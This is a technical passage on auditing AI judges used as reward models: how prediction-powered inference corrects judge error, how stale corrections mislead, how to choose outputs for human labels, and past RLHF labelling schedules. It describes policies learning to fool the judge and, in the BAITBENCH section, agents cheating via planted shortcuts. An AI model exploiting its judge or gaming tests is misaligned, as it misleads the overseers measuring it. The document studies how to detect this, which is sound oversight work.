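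Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For each of three pairs of models, they used 10% of the votes as labels (about 41 to 49 votes) and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. An interval from the labels alone, which they didn't include, would have been about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, and with so few labels their verdicts seem to have added nothing.

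Rogan-Gladen is the better choice when a team has no fresh labels but has good reason to think the judge's error rates are unchanged. In the earlier example, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 55% to 75%. If the policy has improved, Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates correctly estimates that 79% of outputs are good. Subtracting the old 5-point correction gives 70%, which is too low because the correction needed changes with the share of good outputs. If the policy has instead learned to fool the judge, both estimates are too high, and Rogan-Gladen's is further off. Such exploitation is the main worry when training against a judge, so old error rates are rarely a safe basis for this calculation.

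### What a stale correction does

Suppose the team skips the audit and reuses the correction from an earlier one. In that audit, the judge passed 4% of the 200 outputs when people failed them and failed 2% when people passed them, so the correction subtracts 2 points. The judge now passes 80% of outputs, which gives a corrected estimate of 78%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% interval from 74.5% to 81.5%, but people would pass 70% of the outputs, which is below the interval.

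The stale interval is narrower than the fresh one because the judge disagreed with people less often in the earlier audit. With 1,000 old labels, the stale interval would shrink further, to between 76.3% and 79.7%.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, used real judges to measure the harm from reusing old error rates. The study used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents fix real software issues and the software's own tests check whether the fix works. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as the same agent running on GPT-5 and then GPT-5.1, and had three frozen judges rate their patches for 250 issues to estimate how much better the newer version was. The raw change in the judges' pass rate was wrong by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the newer version's pass rate with the error rates from the older version raised the average error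 to 19.5 points.

The reason lies in the Rogan-Gladen division. Li shows that a stale correction of this kind is wrong by

(change in pass rate caused by the change in the judge's error rates) / (old true-positive rate − old false-positive rate).

The judges in the study were lenient, with median false-positive rates of 40% to 66% across the agents. A judge that passes 90% of good patches and 66% of bad ones has a divisor of 0.24 (0.90 − 0.66), so any change in its error rates has about four times the effect on the estimate that it would have with a divisor of 1. In 24.6% of Li's resampled datasets, at least one older version had a divisor of zero or less, so the correction was undefined.

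Subtracting the old correction would not have caused this. Subtracting the same number from both versions' pass rates doesn't change the difference between them, so the error stays at 3.8 points. A stale correction therefore neither helps nor hurts when a team compares two checkpoints, but it does harm when the team wants to know how good the policy is now.

The judges also erred in a consistent direction, passing more of the failed patches from stronger agents. The average rank correlation between an agent's solve rate and how readily the judges passed its failures on the same issues was 0.82. In one pair, the newer version solved 0.4 points fewer issues than the older one, but two judges scored it 8.0 and 9.6 points higher. If the same thing happens during training, a stale correction will tend to leave the newer policy's score too high. However, Li tested finished releases and didn't train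 any of them against the judges, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a training run.

The effect was similar but smaller with expert human labels on web agents. Across 15 automatic evaluators and four agents, using error rates from another agent raised the average comparison error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

Li also simulated fresh audits, in which people label the outputs of both versions on the same tasks. On the web-agent data, 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true difference 93.3% of the time with 40 tasks and 94.5% with 160. But the judges saved few labels. With 80 tasks, the intervals were 13% narrower than with the labels alone, and on the coding data only 5% narrower. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few tasks where they differ, and a judge's mistakes can hide such a small difference. On average,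 the judges' verdicts multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.64 for estimating one agent's success rate, but by only 1.30 for comparing two. A team that wants to know whether the policy has improved since the last re-audit should plan to get most of its evidence from people.

### Pooling labels from several audits

A team that audits regularly will have several earlier corrections, some of them recent. Averaging them reduces sampling error but adds bias if the judge's error has been growing. The balance between sampling error and bias depends on how fast the judge's error grows between audits.

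The simplest method averages the last w audits, including the current one. Suppose each audit has 200 labels and the variance of f − Y is 0.13, as in the example, so one correction has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the true correction grows by g points from one audit to the next, the average lags behind by g × (w − 1)/2 points. The total squared error is then

6.5/w + g² × (w − 1)²/4.

The table gives the square root of this, the typical error of the correction in points.

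| Growth of the correction between audits | Latest audit only | Last two | Last three | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 points | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 point | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 points | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 4 points | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 8 points | 2.5 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 12.1 |

If the correction grows by a point or less between audits, pooling three audits reduces the error in the estimated correction by more than a quarter. If it grows by 4 points or more, it is better to use only the latest audit. These figures come from a calculation that assumes steady growth, but a real judge's error may jump instead. Pooling helps more when audits are smaller, because each one is noisier. With 50 labels per audit, pooling two would still help at a growth of 4 points.

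Discounting keeps every audit but multiplies each one's weight by a factor β for every audit since then. With β = 0.5, the latest audit gets half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If the correction grows steadily, this has the same variance and lag as averaging the last three audits. After a sudden jump, one new audit moves the discounted estimate half the way to the new level, but moves the three-audit average only a third of the way. After three new audits, the average has fully caught up, while discounting still gives an eighth of the weight to old data.

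In the running example, the correction rose from 2 points to 10. Averaging the two audits gives a correction of 6 points, so the estimate is 74% with an interval from 70.9% to 77.1%, which still excludes the true value of 70%. A simple precaution is to compare the corrections before pooling the audits. Here they differ by 8 points, with a standard error of 3.1 on the difference, so the team should drop the older audit. But with only 200 labels per audit, this check would miss most changes of 2 or 3 points.

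If the policy is improving and the judge's error rates are stable, the team should pool the error rates rather than the correction, which changes as the policy improves. If the policy is exploiting the judge, the false-positive rate rises, and the team should pool neither.

A team can choose the weight λ using labels from earlier audits and compute the correction from the latest audit. Chen and colleagues show that PPI++ gives an unbiased estimate with any weight that doesn't depend on the new labels. If the old λ is out of date, the new estimate is less precise but still correct on average.

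### Putting the correction into the training objective

So far, the correction only improves a measurement. The same idea can also change what the policy or the reward model learns. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the general form for a training loss:

corrected loss = (loss on labelled data, with human labels) + λ × (loss on unlabelled data, with the judge's labels − loss on labelled data, with the judge's labels).

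For any fixed model, the corrected loss equals on average the loss the team would get if people had labelled everything. It is harder to use with large networks because, on the pairs people have labelled, it subtracts the loss on the judge's labels. If the judge and the person disagree on one of these pairs, a reward model that memorises the pair can make its score gap as large as it likes in the person's favour, and the corrected loss falls without limit. The guarantees in *PPI++* cover simpler models, such as logistic regression, where the prediction for a single example can't change so freely.

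Two papers apply such corrections to DPO. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) adds a term for the difference between human and AI labels, along with weights for differences in the data's distribution. A variant estimates preference probabilities directly, without assuming a reward model. Both versions reportedly beat simple mixtures of human and AI labels. *DeDPO* (2026) uses a debiased loss to train diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It outperformed training on uncorrected AI labels and matched or outperformed training on human labels alone. But generating images is very different from writing answers, and DPO usually trains on pairs collected in advance, so these results don't show how well a correction works as the policy changes.

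In reinforcement learning, the correction would change the reward of each labelled response. Suppose people label 4 of the 64 responses in a training step. To correct the judge's bias fully, each labelled response has to stand for 16, so its reward becomes f + 16 × (Y − f), where f is the judge's score and Y is the human label. A wrong answer that the judge accepted would get a reward of 1 − 16 = −15, and one such response could dominate the update. Multiplying the difference by 4 instead of 16 would make training more stable but remove only a quarter of the bias. The experiments on the two DPO methods don't test this kind of update.

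### Why the audit labels must not tune the judge

All of these estimates assume that the judge hasn't been trained on the labels used to measure its error. Angelopoulos and colleagues require a predictor that is independent of the data in the analysis, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeats the condition. If the team in the example retrained its reward model on the 200 audited outputs until the model agreed with nearly all of those labels, the measured correction would drop to about zero. But the model might still overrate new outputs as much as before, in which case the team would report 80% instead of 70%.

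Rewriting a prompted judge's instructions has the same effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned its prompt on 15 repositories until its ratings exactly matched the human ratings on 80% of them. With the same prompt, the judge matched 51.9% of the human ratings on the full set of 54. If the 54 include those 15, the judge matched 12 of the 15 and 16 of the other 39 (41%).

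Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation. With only 15 cases, the 95% interval around 80% runs from about 52% to 96%. The labels also differ, because senior engineers scored the 15 and a model tuned to their scores labelled the other 39. (Elsewhere, Wahi gives the size of the tuning subset as 10.) The 51.9% may be slightly too high, since it was the best result from six rounds of changes to the judge, all scored on the same 54 repositories.

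Trying many prompts is enough to cause a gap like this, even if none is really better. Suppose ten prompts each match the reference 52% of the time and make independent mistakes. On 15 cases, the best would score about 72% on average. On 200 cases, the best would score about 57%, so a larger tuning set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Splitting each batch of new labels between tuning and measurement avoids the problem but leaves fewer labels for each. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) offers an alternative for models that learn from the labels. The team divides the labels into, say, five parts, trains five models that each leave out one part, and measures each model's error on the part it didn't see. Every label then helps with both training and correction. Zrnic and Candès found that this consistently gave more precise results than a single split. The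 method requires training the judge several times, which is practical for a small reward model. It doesn't work for a prompt that a person rewrites by hand, because the person remembers the cases from one round to the next.

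## Choosing which outputs humans should label

If the judge is wrong about 11% of the policy's current outputs, people who label a random sample of 200 will find only about 22 mistakes. A team can find more by sending people the outputs where a mistake looks likely. The estimate of the judge's error rate stays unbiased if every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the team weights the labels to make up for the uneven selection.

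### Unsure judges and disagreeing judges

When a judge reports a probability that an output is good, the team can focus human labelling on outputs with a probability near 0.50. A simple rule is to make the chance of labelling an output proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the judge's probability. People then label an output with a probability of 0.97 about one-ninth as often as one with a probability of 0.50.

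Training against the judge undermines this rule because it raises the scores of wrong answers, so people see fewer and fewer of them. In Wang's example of the miscounted pictures, the wrong answer scored 0.82, so people would see it only 59% as often as an answer that scored 0.50.

A team that runs two judges can instead label the outputs on which they disagree. With yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one judge is wrong about each disputed output, so the labels show which judge is better. As with an ensemble of reward models, this method misses mistakes that both judges make. Different judges can make the same mistakes: a Llama judge sometimes accepted wrong answers that Wang's larger Qwen judges had also accepted.

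*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing items for human labeling in a simulation. Three judges scored a stream of 10,000 items, and the budget allowed human labels on about a fifth of them. For the same precision, choosing items on which the judges were unsure required about as many labels as random selection, while choosing items on which the judges' scores differed most required markedly more.

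The design of the simulation probably explains part of this. Human verdicts were nearly random on 20% of the items, and the judges' scores contained almost no information about which items those were. Real judges may do better, but low judge confidence still may not identify the outputs on which human verdicts are hardest to predict.

### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024) call their solution active statistical inference. It corrects the judge's average verdict with human labels, as prediction-powered inference does, but gives each output its own chance π of getting a label. With f for the judge's verdict and Y for the human one, as before, each output contributes

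f + (Y − f)/π if a person labels it, and f if nobody does.

The average of these contributions estimates the share of good outputs. If an output has a 4% chance of selection, its correction counts 25 times when a person labels it and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. This works for any selection probability π above zero, provided the team sets it before seeing the human label.

The choice of π therefore affects only the precision of the estimate. Most of the sampling error comes from outputs where the judge's error is large and π is small. For a fixed number of labels, the sampling error is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error. With yes-or-no verdicts, the squared error is 1 when the judge is wrong and 0 when it is right, so its expected value is the judge's error rate on outputs of that kind.

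Suppose a team has 10,000 outputs and 200 labels. Two judges disagree on 20% of the outputs. The main judge is wrong about 35% of these disputed outputs and 5% of the agreed ones, which makes 11% overall. The allocation works as follows:

1. Take the square roots of the error rates: √0.35 = 0.592 and √0.05 = 0.224.
2. Multiply each by the size of its group: 0.2 × 0.592 = 0.118 and 0.8 × 0.224 = 0.179.
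3. Divide the 200 labels in that ratio, which gives about 80 to disputed outputs and 120 to agreed ones.

Each of the 2,000 disputed outputs has a 4% chance of being labeled, so one label represents 25 outputs. Each of the 8,000 agreed outputs has a 1.5% chance, so one label represents about 67. People would find about 28 mistakes among the disputed outputs and 6 among the agreed ones. Weighting each mistake by the number of outputs its label represents gives an estimated error rate of (28 × 25 + 6 × 66.7)/10,000, or 11%. The unweighted rate, 34 mistakes in 200 labels, would be 17%, which is too high because disputed outputs are labeled more often.

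Disputed outputs are seven times as likely to contain a mistake but only 2.6 times as likely to get a label, because the labelling rate is proportional to the square root of the error rate. The gain in precision is also modest. If the team labels exactly 80 disputed outputs and 120 others, the standard error of the estimated error rate is 1.9 points, against 2.2 for a simple random sample of 200. Matching that precision with a simple random sample would take about 267 labels. Roughly half of the gain comes from sampling the two groups separately, and the team would keep that half even if it labelled both groups at the same rate.

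### What an audit of disputed outputs misses

Suppose the policy learns to write wrong answers that both judges accept, and the error rate on agreed outputs rises from 5% to 30%. The judge's overall error rate would nearly triple, to 31%. A team that used all 200 labels on disputed outputs would find about 70 mistakes both before and after the change, so its audit would not detect the increase.

The table gives the standard error of the estimated overall error rate for four ways of spending 200 labels.

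| Labels on disputed outputs | Labels on agreed outputs | Before the change (true rate 11%) | After the change (true rate 31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40, by simple random sampling | About 160 | 2.2 points | 3.3 points |
| 80 | 120 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 180 | 20 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 0 | No estimate | No estimate |

The 80/120 split was best for the old error rates. After the change, the best split would be about 43/157, which is close to random sampling. The old split is now slightly less precise than a random sample, but it is still unbiased, and the number of mistakes among its 120 agreed outputs rises from about 6 to about 36. Guessing wrong about where the mistakes are reduces precision, but the sample can still detect them as long as no group is left out completely.

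This is the reason for a random minimum, which guarantees every output some chance of selection, however safe it looks. A small random sample is enough to detect a large rise in errors. If people label 20 randomly chosen agreed outputs and the team raises an alarm at four or more mistakes, the false-alarm rate is about 2% and the chance of catching the rise to 30% is 89%. Estimating the error rate takes more labels, because with only 20, each label represents 400 outputs and a single mistake adds four percentage points to the estimate.

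#### An example with two judges that mostly agree

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether the agent had cheated in each run. They agreed on 93.6% of the 1,258 runs and disagreed on about 80.

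The benchmark's developers report checking the judges against human annotations. How much they can learn from this depends on which runs people annotate. Annotating only the runs on which the judges disagree would show which judge to prefer in a dispute, but not how often either judge is right overall, because it would leave out the roughly 1,180 runs on which they agree.

They would also see mostly one kind of task. In the task whose labels are pure noise, one judge found cheating in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. The two judges' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.52. These figures imply that the judges disagreed on about 13% of the noise runs, which would account for roughly 55 of the 80 disputes.

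Shared mistakes are plausible here because both judges worked from the same instructions. On the noise task, agents often read the test answers and used them to compare candidate models. The instructions said this was not cheating in itself if the submitted solution didn't depend on those answers. A person who does count it as cheating would disagree with both judges on runs where the judges agree, so checking only the runs where they disagree would miss the problem. Adding another AI judge wouldn't reveal it either. A third model, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude on 93.5%, but high agreement between judges that see the same evidence doesn't prove they are right.

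### How low the random minimum can go

Websites that rank language models by human votes often show the strongest models more than the others to save votes. A team that compares saved checkpoints of its policy may want to do the same. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes PP-Rank, a method for ranking models from votes collected this way. It weights each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would show that pair of models, and uses an AI judge's predictions on extra prompts to reduce the sampling error. Like PPI++, it tunes how much the predictions count.

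The test used ten models, 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the AI judge rated. A reward model simulated all the human votes. Nine times in ten, the site picked a pair from the five models currently leading. Otherwise, it picked at random from all 45 pairs.

The weights were essential when selection was uneven. Sargent and colleagues computed 90% intervals for the difference in strength between each pair of models and reported how often the interval contained the true difference for the worst pair. Without weights, the figure was only 40% for human votes alone and almost zero for PPI++, which assumes random selection. With weights, it was 88% for both human votes alone and PP-Rank. PP-Rank's intervals for the models' scores were also 19% narrower than those from weighted human votes alone, about the reduction that 50% more votes would give. When the rule chose pairs almost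 evenly, the unweighted methods did about as well as the weighted ones.

Sargent and colleagues also prove that random selection must continue as votes accumulate. If the chance of showing a pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual speed, where four times the data halves the error. This remains true with an AI judge unless the judge predicts every vote exactly, which a fixed judge can't do because individual human preferences vary.

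A better judge allows a smaller minimum. In a second simulation with four models, where some were far more expensive to run than others, PP-Rank lowered the minimum as far as it could without losing precision. This cut the cost of running the models by 53% with a judge that knew the true preference probabilities, by 14% with a judge halfway between that and a useless one, and by 0.2% with the useless judge. During training against a judge, a minimum that is large enough while the judge is accurate may be too small once the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

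### Learning where to label as labels arrive

The worked allocation assumed that the team already knew the judge's error rate in each group. Gao, Hu and colleagues developed a method, AAELI, that learns where to label during the audit:

1. Label outputs at a uniform rate until 30 labels are available.
2. Fit a model to the labels so far. It predicts the human verdict from the judges' scores and other features of the output, and also how much the verdict varies.
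3. For the next output, make the chance of labelling proportional to the predicted standard deviation of the human verdict. Keep the chance above a fixed minimum, and scale it so that the average stays within the budget.
4. Weight each new label by the inverse of its chance of selection, update the estimate, and return to step 2.

This rule differs from one based on the square root of the judge's squared error when the judge makes predictable mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts every refusal and people reject every one. The judge's error on refusals is as large as it can be, but the human verdict doesn't vary. After a few labels, the fitted model predicts the rejections, so more labels on refusals add little to the estimate. The two rules are the same when the judge's verdict is already the best possible prediction of the human verdict.

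The method produces an anytime-valid interval, so the team can stop labeling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. The interval is built from a betting game. For every possible value of the share of good outputs, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the game is fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If it is wrong, the gambler's money tends to grow. The 95% interval contains every value whose gambler has not yet reached 20 units. The method decides how to use the judges' scores in the bets with empirical likelihood, which combines several sources of information without assuming a particular distribution.

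#### How much the choice of outputs saves

In the simulation, AAELI needed an average of 620 labels for an interval ten points wide. Active statistical inference needed 734, and prediction-powered inference with random labelling needed 880.

Most of this saving seems to come from how the interval is computed rather than from which items are chosen. When Gao, Hu and colleagues changed only the choice of items, their learned rule used 10.4% fewer labels than random selection for an interval six points wide. When they kept random selection and changed only the computation, their method used 36.4% fewer labels than ordinary prediction-powered inference for an interval seven points wide. The two methods in the second comparison also place their bets differently, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using the judges better.

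Their theory explains why choosing outputs helps so little. The gain over random selection depends on how much the standard deviation of the human verdict differs between outputs. For yes-or-no verdicts, the standard deviation is 0.5 when people are evenly split, 0.4 when 80% agree and 0.3 when 90% agree. Unless the human verdict is nearly certain on many outputs, the standard deviations are too similar for the choice to matter much.

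They also estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with human votes on Chatbot Arena, using three cheaper judges to guide the labelling. The true rate was about 62%. AAELI needed about 870 labels for an interval ten points wide, and the best alternative needed about 1,100. But a team that looks at the results only once could get an ordinary interval of that width from about 360 random labels, so for an audit of fixed size, being able to stop at any time requires more extra labels than the selection method saves.

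#### Biased, correlated and jointly failing judges

Gao, Hu and colleagues then made the simulated judges worse in three separate ways. They biased every judge upwards, by an amount that would turn a score of 0.50 into 0.82. They raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. On the same 8% of items for all judges, they reversed how the scores responded to a hidden factor that influenced the human verdicts. The intervals' guarantee held in each test, and AAELI still needed the fewest labels of the methods they compared.

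The guarantee still holds because it depends only on selecting items at random. A bad judge widens the interval but doesn't shift it away from the true value. The joint failure is the most relevant test for an audit during training, since labels on disputed outputs would miss many of those mistakes.

But in these tests the judges were equally bad throughout. The method assumes that the items come from one unchanging population and that human labels contain no errors. A policy in training breaks the first assumption because its outputs change. If human verdicts on some kind of output were predictable early on, the fitted model would allocate few labels to it and would be slow to detect when those verdicts became unpredictable. A team using this method should therefore apply it to one saved checkpoint's outputs at a time, starting each with a new round of uniform labelling.

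### Labels that correct individual verdicts

A team may also want human labels to help it correct individual verdicts. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where people would reverse an AI judge's choice between two answers. A frozen reward model turns each pair of answers into a list of numbers, and a small network learns from human labels to predict whether the judge's choice is right. A step called transport passes evidence from checked pairs to similar unchecked ones. AURA then reverses choices that look wrong and asks people about pairs that remain uncertain.

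On 2,949 coding comparisons, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 63.9% of the time. AURA raised this to 67.2% with about 101 human labels, while four standard classifiers, each trained on 590 labels, lowered it. Correcting 101 randomly chosen comparisons by hand would fix about 36 mistakes and add 1.2 points, so a good part of AURA's 3.3-point gain probably came from comparisons that nobody checked. With Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker judge, AURA raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 labels, though the result varied by almost ten points between runs.

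Here too, the choice of comparisons seems to matter little, and far less than the transport step that spreads the labels. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full method gained 3.33 points when AURA chose the comparisons for people to label and 2.80 when they were chosen at random. When the small network was left untrained, random choice did better, gaining 2.59 points against 1.17 for AURA's choice. Every version without the transport step made the judge's verdicts much worse, lowering agreement to between 40% and 53%.

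AURA could be useful for cleaning a batch of preference data before training, but its labels don't directly measure the judge's error rate. People see the comparisons the method is least certain about, so the share of mistakes among them doesn't represent the share among all comparisons. To estimate the error rate, the team would need to give every comparison a known chance of selection or label a separate random sample.

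Labels left over from ordinary quality review have the same defect. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that reviewers typically focus on fluent or high-impact outputs and skip weaker ones. If nobody recorded how likely each output was to be reviewed, the team can't calculate weights for the labels. Treating all unreviewed outputs as bad doesn't solve the problem and causes severe bias of its own.

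### Labels for measuring and labels for retraining

The best labels for measuring a judge aren't always the best for retraining it. For example, if people always reject refusals, a few labels are enough to measure the judge's error on them, but a reward model that accepts all refusals may need many examples, on many kinds of request, to learn to reject them. Conversely, the measuring rule gives the most labels to outputs on which people are evenly split, because the verdicts vary so much, but one person's verdict on such an output teaches the judge very little.

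Using one set of labels for both purposes can also give a false picture of progress. Suppose the team labels only disputed outputs, which make up 20% of the total, and retrains its reward model on them. The model's error rate falls from 35% to 20% on new disputed outputs but rises from 5% to 10% on the rest. A second audit of disputed outputs would show a large improvement, even though the overall error rate has risen from 11% to 12%.

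The simplest remedy is again to split the labels. With 200 labels, the team might collect 100 on random outputs for measurement and 100 on outputs chosen for retraining. If the judge's error rate were 11%, the standard error of the estimate would be 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 if all 200 outputs were random. Once the team has recorded the result, it can also use the random half for retraining, as long as the next audit uses new outputs. Splitting the labels may not hurt retraining much, since D2PO trained policies about as well on random pairs as on uncertain ones for most tasks.

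A team that can't afford separate labels for testing and training can use each label for both, as long as it tests first. In AAELI, the model that predicts the human verdict on an output has learned only from earlier labels, so each new label tests a prediction before it helps train the model. A team could do the same with its reward model by recording the model's score for each output before adding that output's label to the training data.

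This order keeps the estimate of the policy's quality unbiased for a fixed checkpoint, because the share of good outputs doesn't depend on which version of the judge made the predictions. But the judge's error rate changes with every retraining, so averaging over all the labels gives the average error of several judges, most of which the team no longer uses. To estimate the current judge's error rate, the team can use only the labels added since the last retraining.

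## Labelling schedules in published training runs

Between 2017 and 2024, several groups that trained models on human preferences published their labelling schedules. They used most of these labels to retrain the reward model rather than to measure how accurate it still was. The schedules therefore show how often developers retrained a judge, and only indirectly how often they might recheck its accuracy. They also describe older and mostly smaller models, so they are best treated as a historical record.

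### A labelling rate that falls during the run

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the model's scores.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), a quarter of the labels for the simulated robot tasks were for clips from an untrained policy. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to 2 million/(T + 2 million), so by 2 million frames it had fallen to half its initial value. For the Atari games, the paper started with 500 comparisons, then lowered the rate every 5 million frames, keeping it roughly proportional to 5 million/(T + 5 million).

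The reward model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) was meant to be good from the start and to adapt as the agent reached new situations. On Atari, it was trained on only the latest 3,000 of about 5,500 labels, so that new labels would have enough weight.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether labels had to be collected throughout training, using a program that knew the true score in place of people. Agents trained only on early labels did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Christiano and colleagues lowered the labelling rate during training but did not compare this with a constant rate. With human contractors, the schedule was only approximate because people worked at uneven rates. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse, and the paper lists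 uneven labelling as one possible reason.

### Labels throughout a language-model run

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this approach to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They trained it on two style tasks, continuing a book passage in a happy or a vividly descriptive way, and on two summarisation tasks, using Reddit posts and news articles. People picked the best of four outputs at a time.

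Their schedule sets how many labels must have arrived before the nth training episode, where an episode is one prompt and one response:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/T)²).

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, N is the total number of labels, and T is the length of the run, 2 million episodes. At the halfway point, the last bracket is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so three-quarters of the labels collected during training have arrived. The labelling rate falls linearly to zero at the end of the run.

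The procedure was as follows:

1. Collect N₀ labels on the initial policy's outputs and train the reward model on them.
2. Train the policy and send samples of its current outputs to the labellers, keeping at least 1,000 requests waiting for them.
3. Pause training whenever fewer than l(n) labels have come back.
4. Retrain the reward model 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts. Each time, start again from the original language model with a new final layer and go once through all the labels so far.

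The pause keeps the policy from getting ahead of its judge, but training has to wait for human labellers. The next table compares this schedule with the Atari one, assuming that the Atari run lasted 50 million frames and that its labelling rate fell smoothly.

| Share of the run completed | Later labels collected, Atari schedule | Later labels collected, Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 19% |
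| 25% | 52% | 44% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 89% | 94% |

Collecting most of the labels early works better for detecting early failures, like those in Wang's runs, than late ones. The refusals that Liu and colleagues found took hold after at least 58% of the run, by which time this formula has used 83% of the later labels. A team with 60,000 labels could still have several thousand left, but a team with 1,000 later labels would have about 170, too few to detect a small drop in the judge's accuracy.

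Spacing the retrainings by label count also makes them less frequent as training goes on. If the 19 retrainings divided the later labels into 20 equal batches, the first came after about 51,000 episodes, the fifteenth halfway through training, and the last 78% of the way through. The policy would then have trained against a frozen reward model for the final 450,000 episodes.

Ziegler and colleagues also collected some labels at a constant rate to track progress. For each of these, people chose among two outputs from the initial policy and two from the current one. These labels measure the policy rather than the judge, but they would measure both if the judge were tested on each label before training on it.

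#### Where the later labels mattered

For the style tasks, collecting labels during training made no clear difference. When both models had 5,000 labels, people preferred the one trained on labels collected during training 50% of the time for happy text and 52% for descriptive text. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks may need very little data, and 20,000 labels did hardly better than 5,000. The policies had moved 10 and 6 nats from their starting point, so a team does not always need new labels after passing 5 nats, where one of Wang's judges began to fail.

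One paper compares two summarization models trained on 60,000 labels each, one with labels collected throughout training and the other with only early labels. People preferred the first for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The model with only early labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

This is the best evidence in the study for collecting labels during training, but it is weaker than it looks from the percentages. In another comparison on Reddit posts, the model trained on 30,000 labels beat the one trained on 60,000 for 60% of posts. More labels shouldn't make a model worse, so differences between training runs can probably produce gaps of this size. Ziegler and colleagues say a gap between the two labelling methods on an automatic measure of summary quality may be largely noise for the same reason.

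The labellers' preferences were also a questionable gold label. The model trained with continuing labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, perhaps because copying is quick to check. When choosing among four outputs, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only about 40%. Continuing labels therefore brought the policy closer to what the labellers rewarded, including their shortcuts.

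#### Why they planned to switch to batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labelling during training was hard to run. A bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training stopped all three, and the parts were hard to debug separately. Labellers had to respond quickly, which made quality control harder. By the time the system identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model.

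An earlier version used ratings from 1 to 10, which drifted during training as labellers got used to the policy's new outputs. Such drift would also be a problem for a re-audit, because a change in the labellers' standards could look like a change in the judge.

In one run, a coding error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can. This would be useful with any labelling schedule, since labellers may spot an obvious failure long before the next planned check.

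"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposes a batched schedule for later work: collect a batch of labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and then collect another batch on the new policy's outputs.

### Batches without a fixed timetable

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed this plan for Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained four successive sets of reward models, each on all the labels collected by then. The table gives totals for the comparisons they list.

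| Round | New labels | Total labels | New labels involving a policy trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 |
| 2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | 0 |
| 3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | 2,599 |
| 4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | 12,081 |

Fewer than a quarter of the labels involved an output from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the rest compared a summary from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries with either a human-written summary (about 21,500 labels) or another summary from such a model (about 19,000).

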